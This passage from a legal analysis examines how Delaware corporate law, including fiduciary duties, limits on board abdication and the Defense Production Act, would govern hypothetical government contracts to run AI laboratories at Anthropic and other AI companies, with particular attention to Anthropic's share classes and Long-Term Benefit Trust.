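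| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | Only if the contract affects one of those matters |

Because Class F always carries 50.1% of the general vote, the founders keep control even if they sell or give away their other shares. Lichtenberg reported that each of the seven owned about 240 million Class A shares when the company filed. Together they held roughly a tenth of the company, so they would bear about $1.4 billion of the $14 billion that the fee-paying contract costs over five years. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their part of the loss to less than $300 million without changing their voting power.

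The founders vote the Class F share as a group. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, and public investors could then decide the matter. The share disappears if the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. Class T has no such provision, so Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

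Anthropic asked its existing stockholders to approve the founders' voting control before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors who bought shares in November could read about it before buying. An investor who dislikes an operating contract would therefore do better to challenge the directors' decision to accept it than to challenge the voting structure.

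### Who could approve or block the contract

The board could ordinarily approve an operating contract by a simple majority, without a stockholder vote. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust fills four of the board's seven seats and that the founders control the general vote, which fills the other three. On a full board, the trust's four directors could together approve or reject the contract whatever the other three thought, so the founders could not change the outcome without persuading at least one of the four.

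The founders have more influence than three board seats alone would give them. Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is the president and chairs the board. Their staff would negotiate with the government, estimate the lost profit and prepare the papers for the board. Anthropic also counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement that most directors be independent. If the board expected a lawsuit, it would still be wise to have its independent directors review the contract separately.

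Accounts differ on whether the trust itself could stop the contract. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to halt company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. The registration statement is the better guide to their legal powers. Still, trustees who opposed a contract could threaten to replace the four directors before they signed it, and that might work as well as a veto. If the trustees heard about the contract only after it was signed, the new directors would take office with the contract already in place.

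### What the directors and trustees owe

A director elected by the trust has the same duties as one elected by the founders, and the same legal test applies to their decisions. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected the idea that directors owe a special duty to the class of stock that elected them. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and all its stockholders, and at a public benefit corporation they must also balance the three interests listed in the statute.

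Suppose the trustees told their four directors that Anthropic ought to run a government laboratory. The directors could give weight to the trustees' reasons, but they would breach their duties if they voted for the contract simply because the trustees wanted it, without studying the cost to stockholders or the government's plans for the laboratory.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), writing as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal instead of benefiting named people. The trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. They would probably violate that duty if they chose directors who promised to ignore stockholders altogether or directors who cared only about the share price.

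Members of the public cannot sue the trustees as beneficiaries, although the mission concerns all of humanity. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Enforcement therefore depends on people who may lose money when the trustees favour the mission. At OpenAI, by contrast, Delaware's attorney general can take action against the Foundation's directors on humanity's behalf.

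The trust and the Founder LLC probably both count as controlling stockholders. Since 2025, Delaware's statute has applied that term to anyone who can elect most of the board, as well as to anyone with a majority of the votes. Courts scrutinize a decision more closely when a controller gets a benefit from it that other stockholders do not. Neither controller would normally get such a benefit from an operating contract, because the trustees have no financial interest and the founders would lose money alongside everyone else.

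### The charter before the listing

Outside investors had more formal power before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis published that October, the earlier charter let common stockholders elect two directors, investors with preferred stock elect one and the trust elect four. Investors now have no seat of their own, because the founders' votes decide every seat that the trust does not fill.

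The trust's board majority protects the mission only when the trustees fill all four of its seats, and one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. That left three trust directors and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. He could therefore have approved an operating contract over the objections of all three trust directors if the other two non-trust directors had supported him and he had no conflict of interest.

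Investors could also overrule the trustees. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained seats, but neither the company nor its lawyers gave the figures. The pre-listing charter did not contain this rule. It allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes approved, as loops found. Any power to act against the trustees' wishes therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

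Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the investors' power a "kill switch" and think Anthropic had good reason to adopt it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the board harmed both investors and the mission. They consider Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's because investors had a way out, but Fortune reported that they do not think it solved the conflict between mission and profit.

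The listing appears to have moved much of this power to Anthropic's founders and employees. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the two groups together can overrule the trust. The employees' role presumably comes from Class E, which exists for votes on a few protections of this kind. Public investors are unlikely to overrule the trustees without the founders' support, since Class A can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote.

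This could matter if the trustees and founders disagreed about an operating contract. If the founders wanted to run a government laboratory and the trust's directors kept rejecting the plan, the founders could ask employees to help them override the trust. But many employees joined because of Anthropic's stated concern for safety, and they might side with the trustees if the laboratory built offensive weapons.

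### Notice before a capable model changes hands

The pre-listing charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands. Notice gave the trustees time to act through their directors, but no right to refuse. Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, so its board would need to check how much of this rule remains.

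If the rule still applied, some kinds of government access would not trigger it. Laboratory staff could use Claude on Anthropic's own servers, as ordinary customers do, without the company transferring a model. Selling a model to the government would plainly be a transfer, and giving officials their own copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) very probably would be too.

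The most likely arrangement falls between these. Anthropic's laboratory subsidiary might install a copy of Claude on government computers and continue to control who used it. The company could call this a move within its own group, but officials would physically possess the computers, and the contract might let them keep the copy when it ended. If the rule exists to warn trustees before Anthropic loses control of a powerful model, it should cover this arrangement too.

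A model that the laboratory trained from scratch might never require notice, because the government would probably own it from the start and Anthropic would have nothing to transfer. But the company's researchers and methods could make that model more dangerous than any it had sold. The trustees would be better protected if the contract itself required a warning before such training began.

Secrecy could make the notice much less useful, because trustees, like directors, might lack the clearances to learn the reason for a transfer. When the company filed, the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government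 on national security.

### What Anthropic told investors about profit

Anthropic did not promise investors that it would always put their returns first. The cover of its registration statement describes the balancing duty and says the trust should help the company balance its goals responsibly. Further on, the company warns that the trust might use its powers against other stockholders' economic interests (Porcaro, 2026, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*).

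That warning would make it harder for a stockholder to claim surprise if the board gave up profit for safety research. The directors must still consider profit, because their duty to balance comes from the statute and a prospectus cannot remove it. Investors who thought the prospectus had misled them might have a separate claim under securities law.

Other parts of the document would help a plaintiff. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic does not claim to fully maximise profits, but it plays down how much it would pay for safety. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but would take the other steps in the proposal *Pacing the Frontier* only if the whole industry did. Its main business plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

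If the board then lent the government the researchers responsible for that work, a stockholder would ask why the directors had risked something they had described as essential to the business. The directors could answer that enough of those researchers would stay on the commercial side, or that the laboratory was important enough to justify the risk. They would need evidence for either answer, preferably dating from before they signed the contract.

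The experts ABC News quotes think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The board could decide that the company does more good by staying ahead commercially and showing other companies how to build safer models than by running a government laboratory.

### The critics and the company's answers

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, from the website AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and outsiders could not check how easily because the terms were secret. Since the listing, this objection applies less to profit-seeking investors, who now have far fewer votes than the founders. But the trustees may still depend on the consent of the people they are supposed to oversee.

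Others question how the trustees are chosen. The founders helped select the first ones, and under the rules Anthropic has described, serving trustees elect new ones to one-year terms. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

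Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint to AI Lab Watch's. It objects that Fontaine, one of the four people who elect most of the board, runs a leading national security think tank. If this criticism is right, the trustees might welcome government direction too readily. Fontaine's job would not by itself make any director disloyal, since Delaware courts do not presume that directors are biased towards whoever elected them. But if his think tank took money from the agency sponsoring the laboratory, he would be wise to stay out of any decision to replace directors over the contract.

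Anthropic has answered that the trust exists mainly for extreme events. It says it does not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They might instead make sure that the company's leaders have reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from foreign states, before trying to be first to market. The company has also called the trust an experiment, which is a fair reason to have some way of correcting it but a much weaker reason to keep its terms secret.

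By Anthropic's account, the trustees would have little reason to intervene in a routine contract to help officials use Claude. A contract that gave a government Anthropic's most capable models, and the people who know how to build better ones, would be much closer to the extreme events for which Anthropic created the trust.

### The three contracts at Anthropic

The hypothetical contracts would take a much larger part of Anthropic's profit than of Alphabet's. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to figures Mowshowitz cites. At that rate, its operating profit would be about $7.4 billion a year. The fee-paying contract would cost stockholders $2.8 billion a year, or 38% of that profit, and the no-fee contract $3 billion, or 41%. At Alphabet, the no-fee contract would cost about 2.3% of net income.

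These percentages make the contracts look worse than they are, because investors value Anthropic mainly for its expected growth. The fee-paying contract would cost $14 billion over five years, only 1% of the $1.4 trillion valuation the company sought when it listed. But lending its best researchers would put that growth at risk, so the directors should study how the contract would affect future models as well as current profit.

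The fee-paying contract is probably lawful if the laboratory's work serves the responsible development of AI, even if the directors expect stockholders to lose money overall. As at any PBC, uses that conflict with the company's stated purpose would make the contract's lawfulness doubtful. Anthropic's leaders have shown they will refuse some government work, most publicly in their 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of Claude.

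The no-fee contract should pass on the same conditions. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private sale of shares. It could afford to work without a fee, but it has less reason than OpenAI to accept poor terms for government money. It has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. The board should therefore be especially careful about letting the laboratory use computing power that the company itself needs, even if the government repays the cost.

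The company-wide commitment would probably be unlawful for Anthropic, as for any PBC without special charter terms. It would also make the trust nearly pointless, because the trustees would still choose most of the directors but government officials would make the important decisions. The trustees could remove the directors who had agreed to the contract, but that would not cancel it.

The founders have enough votes to pass a charter amendment that would fix the problem, but the board must propose it first, and the trust's directors hold most of the seats. Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that harms its special rights. Courts interpret that protection narrowly, so an amendment that gave the board's decisions to officials but left the trust's right to elect directors untouched might not require a class vote.

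### How Anthropic's directors would decide differently from OpenAI's

Suppose both companies were considering a contract to test models for dangerous abilities, and the government wanted the right to keep a model running after the company had asked for a pause. OpenAI's directors could consider only the Mission when deciding whether to accept that term, and its Safety and Security Committee would have to approve it. Anthropic's directors could also consider the fee, the customers they might lose and the people who depended on the system staying on. No committee outside Anthropic's board is known to have the power to overrule its directors.

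A government might therefore find it easier to agree terms with Anthropic, but the directors would have more to prove afterwards. If they had ignored the cost to stockholders when agreeing to a safety term, they could not cite the charter in their defence, as OpenAI's board could, and a stockholder could argue that they had not properly informed themselves.

It is also less clear who at Anthropic would make an urgent decision. At OpenAI the chief executive or a deputy decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can step in. Stokel-Walker found no equally clear rule in Anthropic's prospectus, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board. An operating contract with Anthropic should name the person who can stop the work, so that officials and executives do not have to work out who that is during a cyberattack.

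## How far a board may bind itself to government direction

The company-wide commitment is probably unlawful at all three companies because a Delaware board must run the company itself. A contract that hands this job to government officials may be invalid no matter how much the government pays.

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. If the charter gives some of the board's powers to another person, that person takes on the duties that go with them. An ordinary contract is not part of the charter, but every contract limits what a board can do later, and no company could function if that alone made a contract invalid. The courts have therefore had to decide how much a board may promise before it unlawfully surrenders its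 authority, which is known as abdication.

### How the courts have defined abdication

In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), six stockholders of the American Independent Oil Company, who together could name a majority of its directors, agreed that their eight directors would vote as a block. All eight had to vote the way any seven of them agreed to, or the way an arbitrator decided if seven could not agree. The stockholders promised to remove any director who disobeyed. Chancellor Collins Seitz of the Court of Chancery refused to enforce these terms because they stopped directors, "in a very substantial way", from using their own judgment in managing the company. The Delaware Supreme Court later struck down the whole agreement on other grounds, but judges still use Seitz's test. A promise by Anthropic's directors to vote for whatever a federal official decided about the company's products would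 plainly fail it.

Forty years later, *Grimes v. Donald* (1996) showed that boards have considerable freedom to make expensive promises. DSC Communications had agreed that its chief executive, James Donald, could leave with up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. A stockholder argued that the directors could no longer supervise Donald. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the payment made interference costly but did not forbid it. The court reasoned that all business decisions limit later ones. For example, a board that has chosen to make bricks is less free to make bottles.

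A penalty can still be so large that a board will not risk triggering it. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), the Court of Chancery allowed a claim against a medical technology company whose chief executive could collect up to $1 billion if two new directors replaced a third of the board.

In *Omnicare v. NCS* (2003), NCS Healthcare's board had agreed to a merger that it could not abandon for a better offer, and two officers who held most of the votes had promised to support it. Omnicare then offered more. A narrow majority of the Delaware Supreme Court held the arrangement unenforceable because it left the directors unable to protect the other stockholders, and said the board should have negotiated an exit. Many lawyers think the decision was wrong, partly because the statute allows a company to promise to put a merger to a stockholder vote. *Omnicare* was about selling a whole company, so it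 does not mean that every five-year contract needs an exit. But a company-wide commitment could affect stockholders as much as a merger, and a board that signed one without an exit would face much the same objection.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reviewed all these cases and many others in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024). Ken Moelis had founded the company, an investment bank. The day before its shares began trading in 2014, the company agreed that its board would need his written consent for eighteen kinds of decision, including the annual budget, dividends, large debts and the appointment of senior officers. The board also had to recommend his candidates for a majority of its seats. The company had disclosed these terms to investors, but Laster still held most of them invalid, because the directors could manage the company only as far as Moelis allowed.

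The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision on January 20, 2026, without ruling on whether the terms were valid. Traynor (2026), writing for the court in *Moelis & Company v. West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explained that because the company could have put the same terms in its charter, they were at most voidable, meaning they stood unless someone challenged them in time. The pension fund had waited almost nine years to sue, past the usual three-year limit.

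Other judges no longer have to follow Laster's reasoning, but the Delaware Supreme Court has not rejected it. In *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026), the court quoted his explanation of the difference between challenging a contract term as written and challenging a particular use of it. The difference would affect when an investor could sue over an operating contract. An investor would normally have three years to argue that the terms themselves were an abdication. After that, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) points out, the investor could still challenge what happened under them, such as an order to withdraw a commercial product. Investors might have longer than three years to challenge the terms if the contract was secret, because courts are reluctant to penalise delay by people who could not have known they had a claim.

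### Ordinary contracts and governance arrangements

Under Laster's test, a court first decides whether a contract is an ordinary commercial deal or an arrangement for governing the corporation. Section 141(a) does not restrict ordinary deals, but a governance arrangement must pass the *Abercrombie* test. Laster wrote that judges can distinguish the two by comparing a contract with clear examples of each. He was answering Moelis's company, which had argued that nobody could draw this line because every contract restricts a board at least a little. He also identified seven features that help to tell the two apart, and the table applies them to the hypothetical contracts.

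| Feature | Fee-paying or no-fee contract | Company-wide commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in the corporation statute | Only the general power to make contracts | Only the general power to make contracts |
| Other party | A customer | An outsider with authority over the board |
| What the terms control | Work inside the laboratory | How the company makes its own decisions |
| Commercial exchange | Staff and expertise for costs, access and perhaps a fee | Unclear without a very large payment |
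| Purpose of the government's control | To get the research it pays for | Control is the main purpose |
| Likely remedy for breach | Money or loss of the contract | A court order to obey |
| Length | Up to five years, renewable | Probably open-ended |

Under this test, the fee-paying and no-fee contracts are both ordinary commercial deals. The lack of a fee may raise questions about waste or the directors' motives, but it does not change who runs the company. A lender can forbid a borrower to pay dividends until it repays the loan, to protect the lender's money. Similarly, the government's right to choose the laboratory's projects ensures that it gets the work it is paying for.

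The company-wide commitment looks much more like a governance arrangement. The government's lawyers would reply that the government is an outsider, whereas in most abdication cases the other party was a stockholder, director or officer. *Hanssen v. Pusey & Jones* (1921) is weak authority against that argument. In that case, a creditor had obtained the right to choose a company's treasurer, who would control its money and run the business mainly for the creditor's benefit. A federal court in Delaware called this a practical nullification of the rule that directors manage the company, but the US Supreme Court later reversed the decision because the lower court had lacked the power to hear the case.

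*In re Bally's Grand* (1997) is a better guide. A company whose only asset was a casino had given a management firm "uninterrupted control" of it. The board could not unreasonably reject the firm's budget, and could end the contract only if a lawyer advised that keeping it would breach the directors' duties. The Court of Chancery allowed a stockholder's challenge to proceed. Under a laboratory contract, the AI company would manage a laboratory owned by the government. The company-wide commitment would reverse these roles, with officials managing the company's entire business.

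Leo Strine, then a vice chancellor, took a different approach from Laster's in *Sample v. Morgan* (2007). He argued that courts should usually judge contracts by whether the directors had met their fiduciary duties, and he would have found abdication only when directors were "essentially no longer in control" of the company. Laster thinks this conflicts with too many earlier cases, and he is probably right, since several of them concerned only one of the board's powers. The disagreement hardly affects the hypothetical deals, because the laboratory contracts would satisfy either judge and the company-wide commitment comes close to the loss of control that even Strine would call abdication.

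The limit on how far a board may bind itself matters more for single clauses in an otherwise ordinary contract. Officials could reasonably insist on approving the laboratory's director, who would be responsible for the work they had bought. A right to approve Anthropic's own chief executive would be much harder to defend, because the Court of Chancery treated that choice as a core function of the board in *Schroeder v. Buhler* (2018). The board also could not promise to withhold the contract's cost from stockholders, because the court held in *Marmon v. Arbinet* (2004) that directors cannot contract away disclosures they have a duty to make. Secrecy that federal law requires is different, but a clause should not go further than that law.

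### Section 122(18) and a government without shares

*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (Davis, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes the uncertainty that Laster's ruling caused for companies with similar agreements. Delaware's legislature responded within months by enacting section 122(18), which since August 1, 2024 has let a corporation contract with current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a). The corporation may promise not to do certain things, or to do them only with someone else's consent. It may also promise that it or its directors will take particular steps. The board must set the minimum the company will accept in return.

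This power covers contracts with stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, so a government that was only a customer could not use it. The government could try to qualify by buying a single share, since the section sets no minimum holding. Anyone can buy Alphabet or Anthropic stock on Nasdaq, but OpenAI is private, so the government would have to get a share from the company or an existing investor. It could also negotiate a larger stake, as the US government did at Intel in 2025. There is no known ruling on whether a single share is enough, and a judge might doubt that an agency with one share and a $10 billion laboratory was contracting as a stockholder.

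If the government held no shares, the parties would have to rely on the general contracting power in section 122(13). The official explanation of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024) confirms that companies can still make the same kinds of promise to outsiders under that power. But section 122(13) does not override section 141(a), so the older abdication cases would still apply. This should make no difference for a contract confined to the laboratory.

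Even a government that owned shares could not use section 122(18) to take over the whole company by contract. Contracts that appoint someone to manage a business remain subject to section 141(a), and the legislature's explanation cites *Bally's* as an example. The new section works best for specific promises, such as not moving a model's weights abroad without the government's consent. It does not allow a contract to bind directors personally or punish them for disobeying. It also does not relax their fiduciary duties, so Alphabet's directors would still need to believe that such a promise would benefit stockholders.

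A contract under section 122(18) also cannot contradict the company's charter or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. OpenAI could not use such a contract to give government officials the final decision on safety, because that would conflict with the mission-only clause in its charter.

### The golden share at US Steel

The US government already has a veto over some decisions at U.S. Steel. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) reports that President Trump allowed Nippon Steel of Japan to buy the company in June 2025 on condition that the two companies signed a national security agreement. The agreement gave the government a golden share, a single share with special rights. According to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025),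 Trump can appoint one director and has a say in decisions that affect steel production in the United States. Under the announced terms, the company needs his consent for decisions such as moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or transferring jobs abroad. When he leaves office, these powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

The president's rights in U.S. Steel fit section 141(a) because they are in the company's charter. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) cited the relevant article when he chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise them. The arrangement is still unusual. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that it is "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies whose takeovers it reviews.

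U.S. Steel's directors still owe their duties to the company and its owner. Nippon Steel, which accepted the government's terms, holds all the ordinary shares, so there are no outside stockholders to object. In *Anadarko v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in its parent's interests. The government's appointee has the same duties as the other directors. The appointee could not vote to keep a loss-making mill open merely because the president wanted it, but could consider how defying the president might harm the company.

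Kimmitt's position differs because he is not a director. Stockholders can normally vote in their own interests, so he can presumably refuse consent for national security reasons. If the government used its vetoes to control the company, a court might have to decide whether the government owed duties to Nippon Steel. It is hard to predict whether Delaware judges would impose such duties on a federal official.

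In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois, after the administration threatened to use its golden share, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. A similar share in an AI company could let officials block the sale of a model or the closure of a laboratory. It would not let them set research priorities, because they could not use a veto to start a project. Public investors at Alphabet or Anthropic would also have more reason to object than Nippon Steel, which negotiated the terms in exchange for a takeover it wanted.

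### Agreements for foreign-owned defence contractors

The Pentagon has long used security agreements to let foreign-owned companies do classified work. Under a proxy agreement, the foreign parent gives its votes to American citizens whom the government has cleared and approved. These proxy holders sit on the board and run the company without instructions from the parent, which keeps a say in only a few matters, such as mergers and bankruptcy. Under a special security agreement, which is less strict, the parent can have its own representatives on the board, but cleared outside directors must outnumber them, and a board committee oversees security. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British arms maker, works under a special security agreement.

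Proxy holders must act in good faith for the company and its owner, in ways consistent with American national security. They do not become the Pentagon's representatives, so they could not accept a bad contract just because an official asked them to. Outside directors under a special security agreement have the usual duties of directors and also promise the government that they will protect classified information. If the parent company asked for details of a classified project, they would have to refuse, even if it owned all the shares.

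These agreements give officials much less power than public direction would. The government approves the people and supervises security, but it does not choose which products the company develops. Its influence comes mainly from its power to withdraw the clearance the company needs for classified work. The agreements are still a useful model for an AI laboratory's subsidiary. A few cleared outside directors could examine secret projects that most of the parent's board could not, while still owing their duties to the company.

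### Writing the contract to protect the board's authority

In a 1931 article that Laster quotes, the lawyer Adolf Berle argued that every corporate action must pass two tests, one of legal power and one of fairness. Even an honest board can fail the first test by signing away powers it has no right to give up, and a board can fail the second by using its lawful powers disloyally. Most improvements to an operating contract help with only one of these tests.

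A separate subsidiary is the most useful of them. The contract would bind the subsidiary, so officials could direct the laboratory without any authority over the parent's board. As sole stockholder, the parent could put government direction in the subsidiary's charter without asking its own investors. It could also form the subsidiary as a limited liability company, which is not subject to section 141(a). The operators of the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories are limited liability companies. But the parent's directors would still have to justify the staff and money they committed and any guarantee of the subsidiary's performance. A subsidiary would not help with the company-wide commitment, because the government would still be directing the parent.

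A fixed term lets directors estimate the cost and reconsider the arrangement when it ends. Five years is a reasonable term for a laboratory. But directors may not give up a central power, even for a short time. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence because it would have restricted a newly elected board's power to negotiate a sale of the company for six months. By that reasoning, even a one-year company-wide commitment could be unlawful.

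A right to terminate is stronger protection because the board can respond when circumstances change. In *Canal Capital v. French* (1992), the Court of Chancery rejected a claim that a board had given up its authority by hiring a firm to manage the company's investments under a contract the board could cancel at any time. The company must also be able to afford to terminate. An exit charge of $5 billion would be less than 4% of Alphabet's 2025 profit but about two-thirds of Anthropic's estimated annual operating profit, so only Anthropic's board might feel unable to leave. The Energy Department's usual right to keep an operator for up to two more years would also weaken the protection, although a short handover period should not be a problem.

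If the government refused a general right to leave, the board could ask for a fiduciary exit clause, which would let the company withdraw when its directors concluded in good faith that continuing would breach their duties. Directors need to negotiate this clause before signing, since courts have denied that directors have "Houdini-like powers" to escape valid contracts. The clause should leave the decision to the directors. In *ACE v. Capital Re* (1999), Strine doubted a merger term that let directors talk to other bidders only if a lawyer advised that their duties required it, because the board has to make that judgment itself.

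The founder's agreement at BRP, an insurance distributor, offers a possible model. After a stockholder sued, BRP's majority holder from before the listing agreed that the company could act without the required consent if its independent directors unanimously decided in good faith that this was best for the company and its stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court ordered the trial judge to set a legal fee for the "modest benefit" this had produced, but did not rule that the change had cured the original terms. Government officials might reject such a clause, since they could not rely on a laboratory that might withdraw during a crisis. They might accept one that required the laboratory to keep essential systems running for six months while another operator took over.

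A charter amendment is the most direct way to comply with section 141(a), which allows the charter to move powers away from the board. Page and Brin have enough votes to pass one at Alphabet once the board proposes it. If the charter already lets the board issue preferred stock on terms it chooses, the board might be able to create a golden share without a stockholder vote. Neither method settles whether the directors acted loyally. An official who received the board's powers might also take on its duties, and few officials could promise to serve both the American public and Alphabet's stockholders. A charter also cannot override the mandatory parts of Delaware law, which for a PBC may include the balancing duty.

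A disinterested committee helps the directors meet Berle's test of fairness. Its members should have no investments or job prospects that depend on the government's decision, and they should have their own advisers and the power to reject the deal. They should record the projected loss, the alternatives and the reasons for each important term, with classified facts in a secure annex. These steps would be good evidence that the directors had acted carefully and honestly. They would not validate a clause that let officials run the company, so the committee's lawyers should check the contract for such clauses before its members spend months negotiating the fee.

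## When the government compels or pressures a company

A board can bargain over fees and exit clauses only if it is free to refuse the contract, and officials who badly want an AI laboratory may not let it refuse. They could issue a legal order or threaten to hurt the company in other ways unless it agrees. Directors have little choice under an order, but they are still responsible for what they decide when threatened.

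### Orders that directors must obey

Directors may not have a company break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. *Massey Energy Company* (2011) concerned a coal producer whose managers had allegedly put output ahead of safety rules before an explosion killed 29 miners. Stockholders asked the Court of Chancery to block the company's sale to a competitor. The judge, Leo Strine, refused, but thought their claims against the directors would probably survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company comply.

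A valid order therefore settles most of the fiduciary question. Suppose officials used a statutory power to order Alphabet to lend a government laboratory some of its computing power. The directors would not have to show that stockholders would gain, because they could not lawfully refuse. If they ignored the order so as to protect profits, they would breach their duty of loyalty, even if the fine was much smaller than the money saved.

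The board would still have to decide how to comply, what payment to seek and whether to challenge the order. Directors who doubt that an order is valid can obey it under protest and ask a court to rule. That is very different from the conduct in *Massey*, where the company kept breaking safety rules after pleading guilty to criminal charges.

A valid federal order also overrides Delaware's rule that the board must run the company, because federal law prevails over state law. A contract that the board signs under threat does not override state law, so the limits on abdication still apply to it.

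### The Defense Production Act

The most likely basis for an order is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require a company to put a defence contract ahead of its other work, and to accept the contract if the president finds the company able to perform it. The Pentagon gives this priority to roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly for routine supplies. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Congress renews the power for limited periods, so a board would first check that it was in force.

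The act would easily cover some of what a government laboratory needs. Anthropic sells access to Claude and Google sells cloud computing, so officials could require either company to serve the laboratory before commercial customers. The act also defines services broadly enough to include work for national defence programmes, and the government could argue that this covers running a laboratory.

But the Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform, and none of the three companies runs laboratories for others. A company can also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in two years. That seems to protect an unreleased model. Officials could rewrite the regulations, but they still could not use a priority order to conscript individual researchers, because the statute itself excludes employment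 contracts.

The government has stretched the Defense Production Act before. In April 2020 it ordered 30,000 ventilators from General Motors, which had never sold one. But General Motors had already begun preparing to make them, so no court had to decide whether the government could compel it. An AI company that resisted would have a good argument that the act does not reach a five-year contract to run a laboratory, and an even better one that it does not let the government direct the company's whole business. The original act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

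A priority order might cost stockholders less than a contract the board negotiated. The regulations bar a supplier from charging the government more than it charges others for comparable work, but they do not require it to charge less. The no-fee contract would cost the company $3 billion a year in lost profit. If officials instead ordered the same amount of computing and technical help at commercial prices, the company would keep most of that profit, although customers who had to wait might switch to other suppliers.

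Section 4557 of title 50 of the US Code protects anyone from damages or penalties for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the statute, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Companies mainly need this protection against customers whose deliveries are late. The wording is broad enough to stop stockholders from collecting damages from directors who obeyed, but no reported decision seems to apply it that way. The section would not prevent an injunction or protect directors who gave the government more than the order required.

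The section also would not reimburse the company if someone else won damages. The companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange under priority orders during the Vietnam War settled with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. Two of the companies then asked the government to cover their costs. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused because the section protects companies from liability but does not require the government to reimburse them.

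The protection can extend to informal requests. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an aircraft maker had delivered dozens of jets late because officials had pressed it, often without formal paperwork, to put military orders first. A federal appeals court threw out a verdict of about $24.5 million against the company and held that it could rely on the act. But those requests concerned priorities that officials could have imposed by order. The decision would help a company much less if officials pressed it to do something the act does not cover.

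A board willing to help might therefore ask officials to issue a formal order. This would be sensible if the order matched what the government could lawfully demand. If the directors invited an order they could have avoided, a stockholder could still argue that their request was the real business decision and ask a court to review it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

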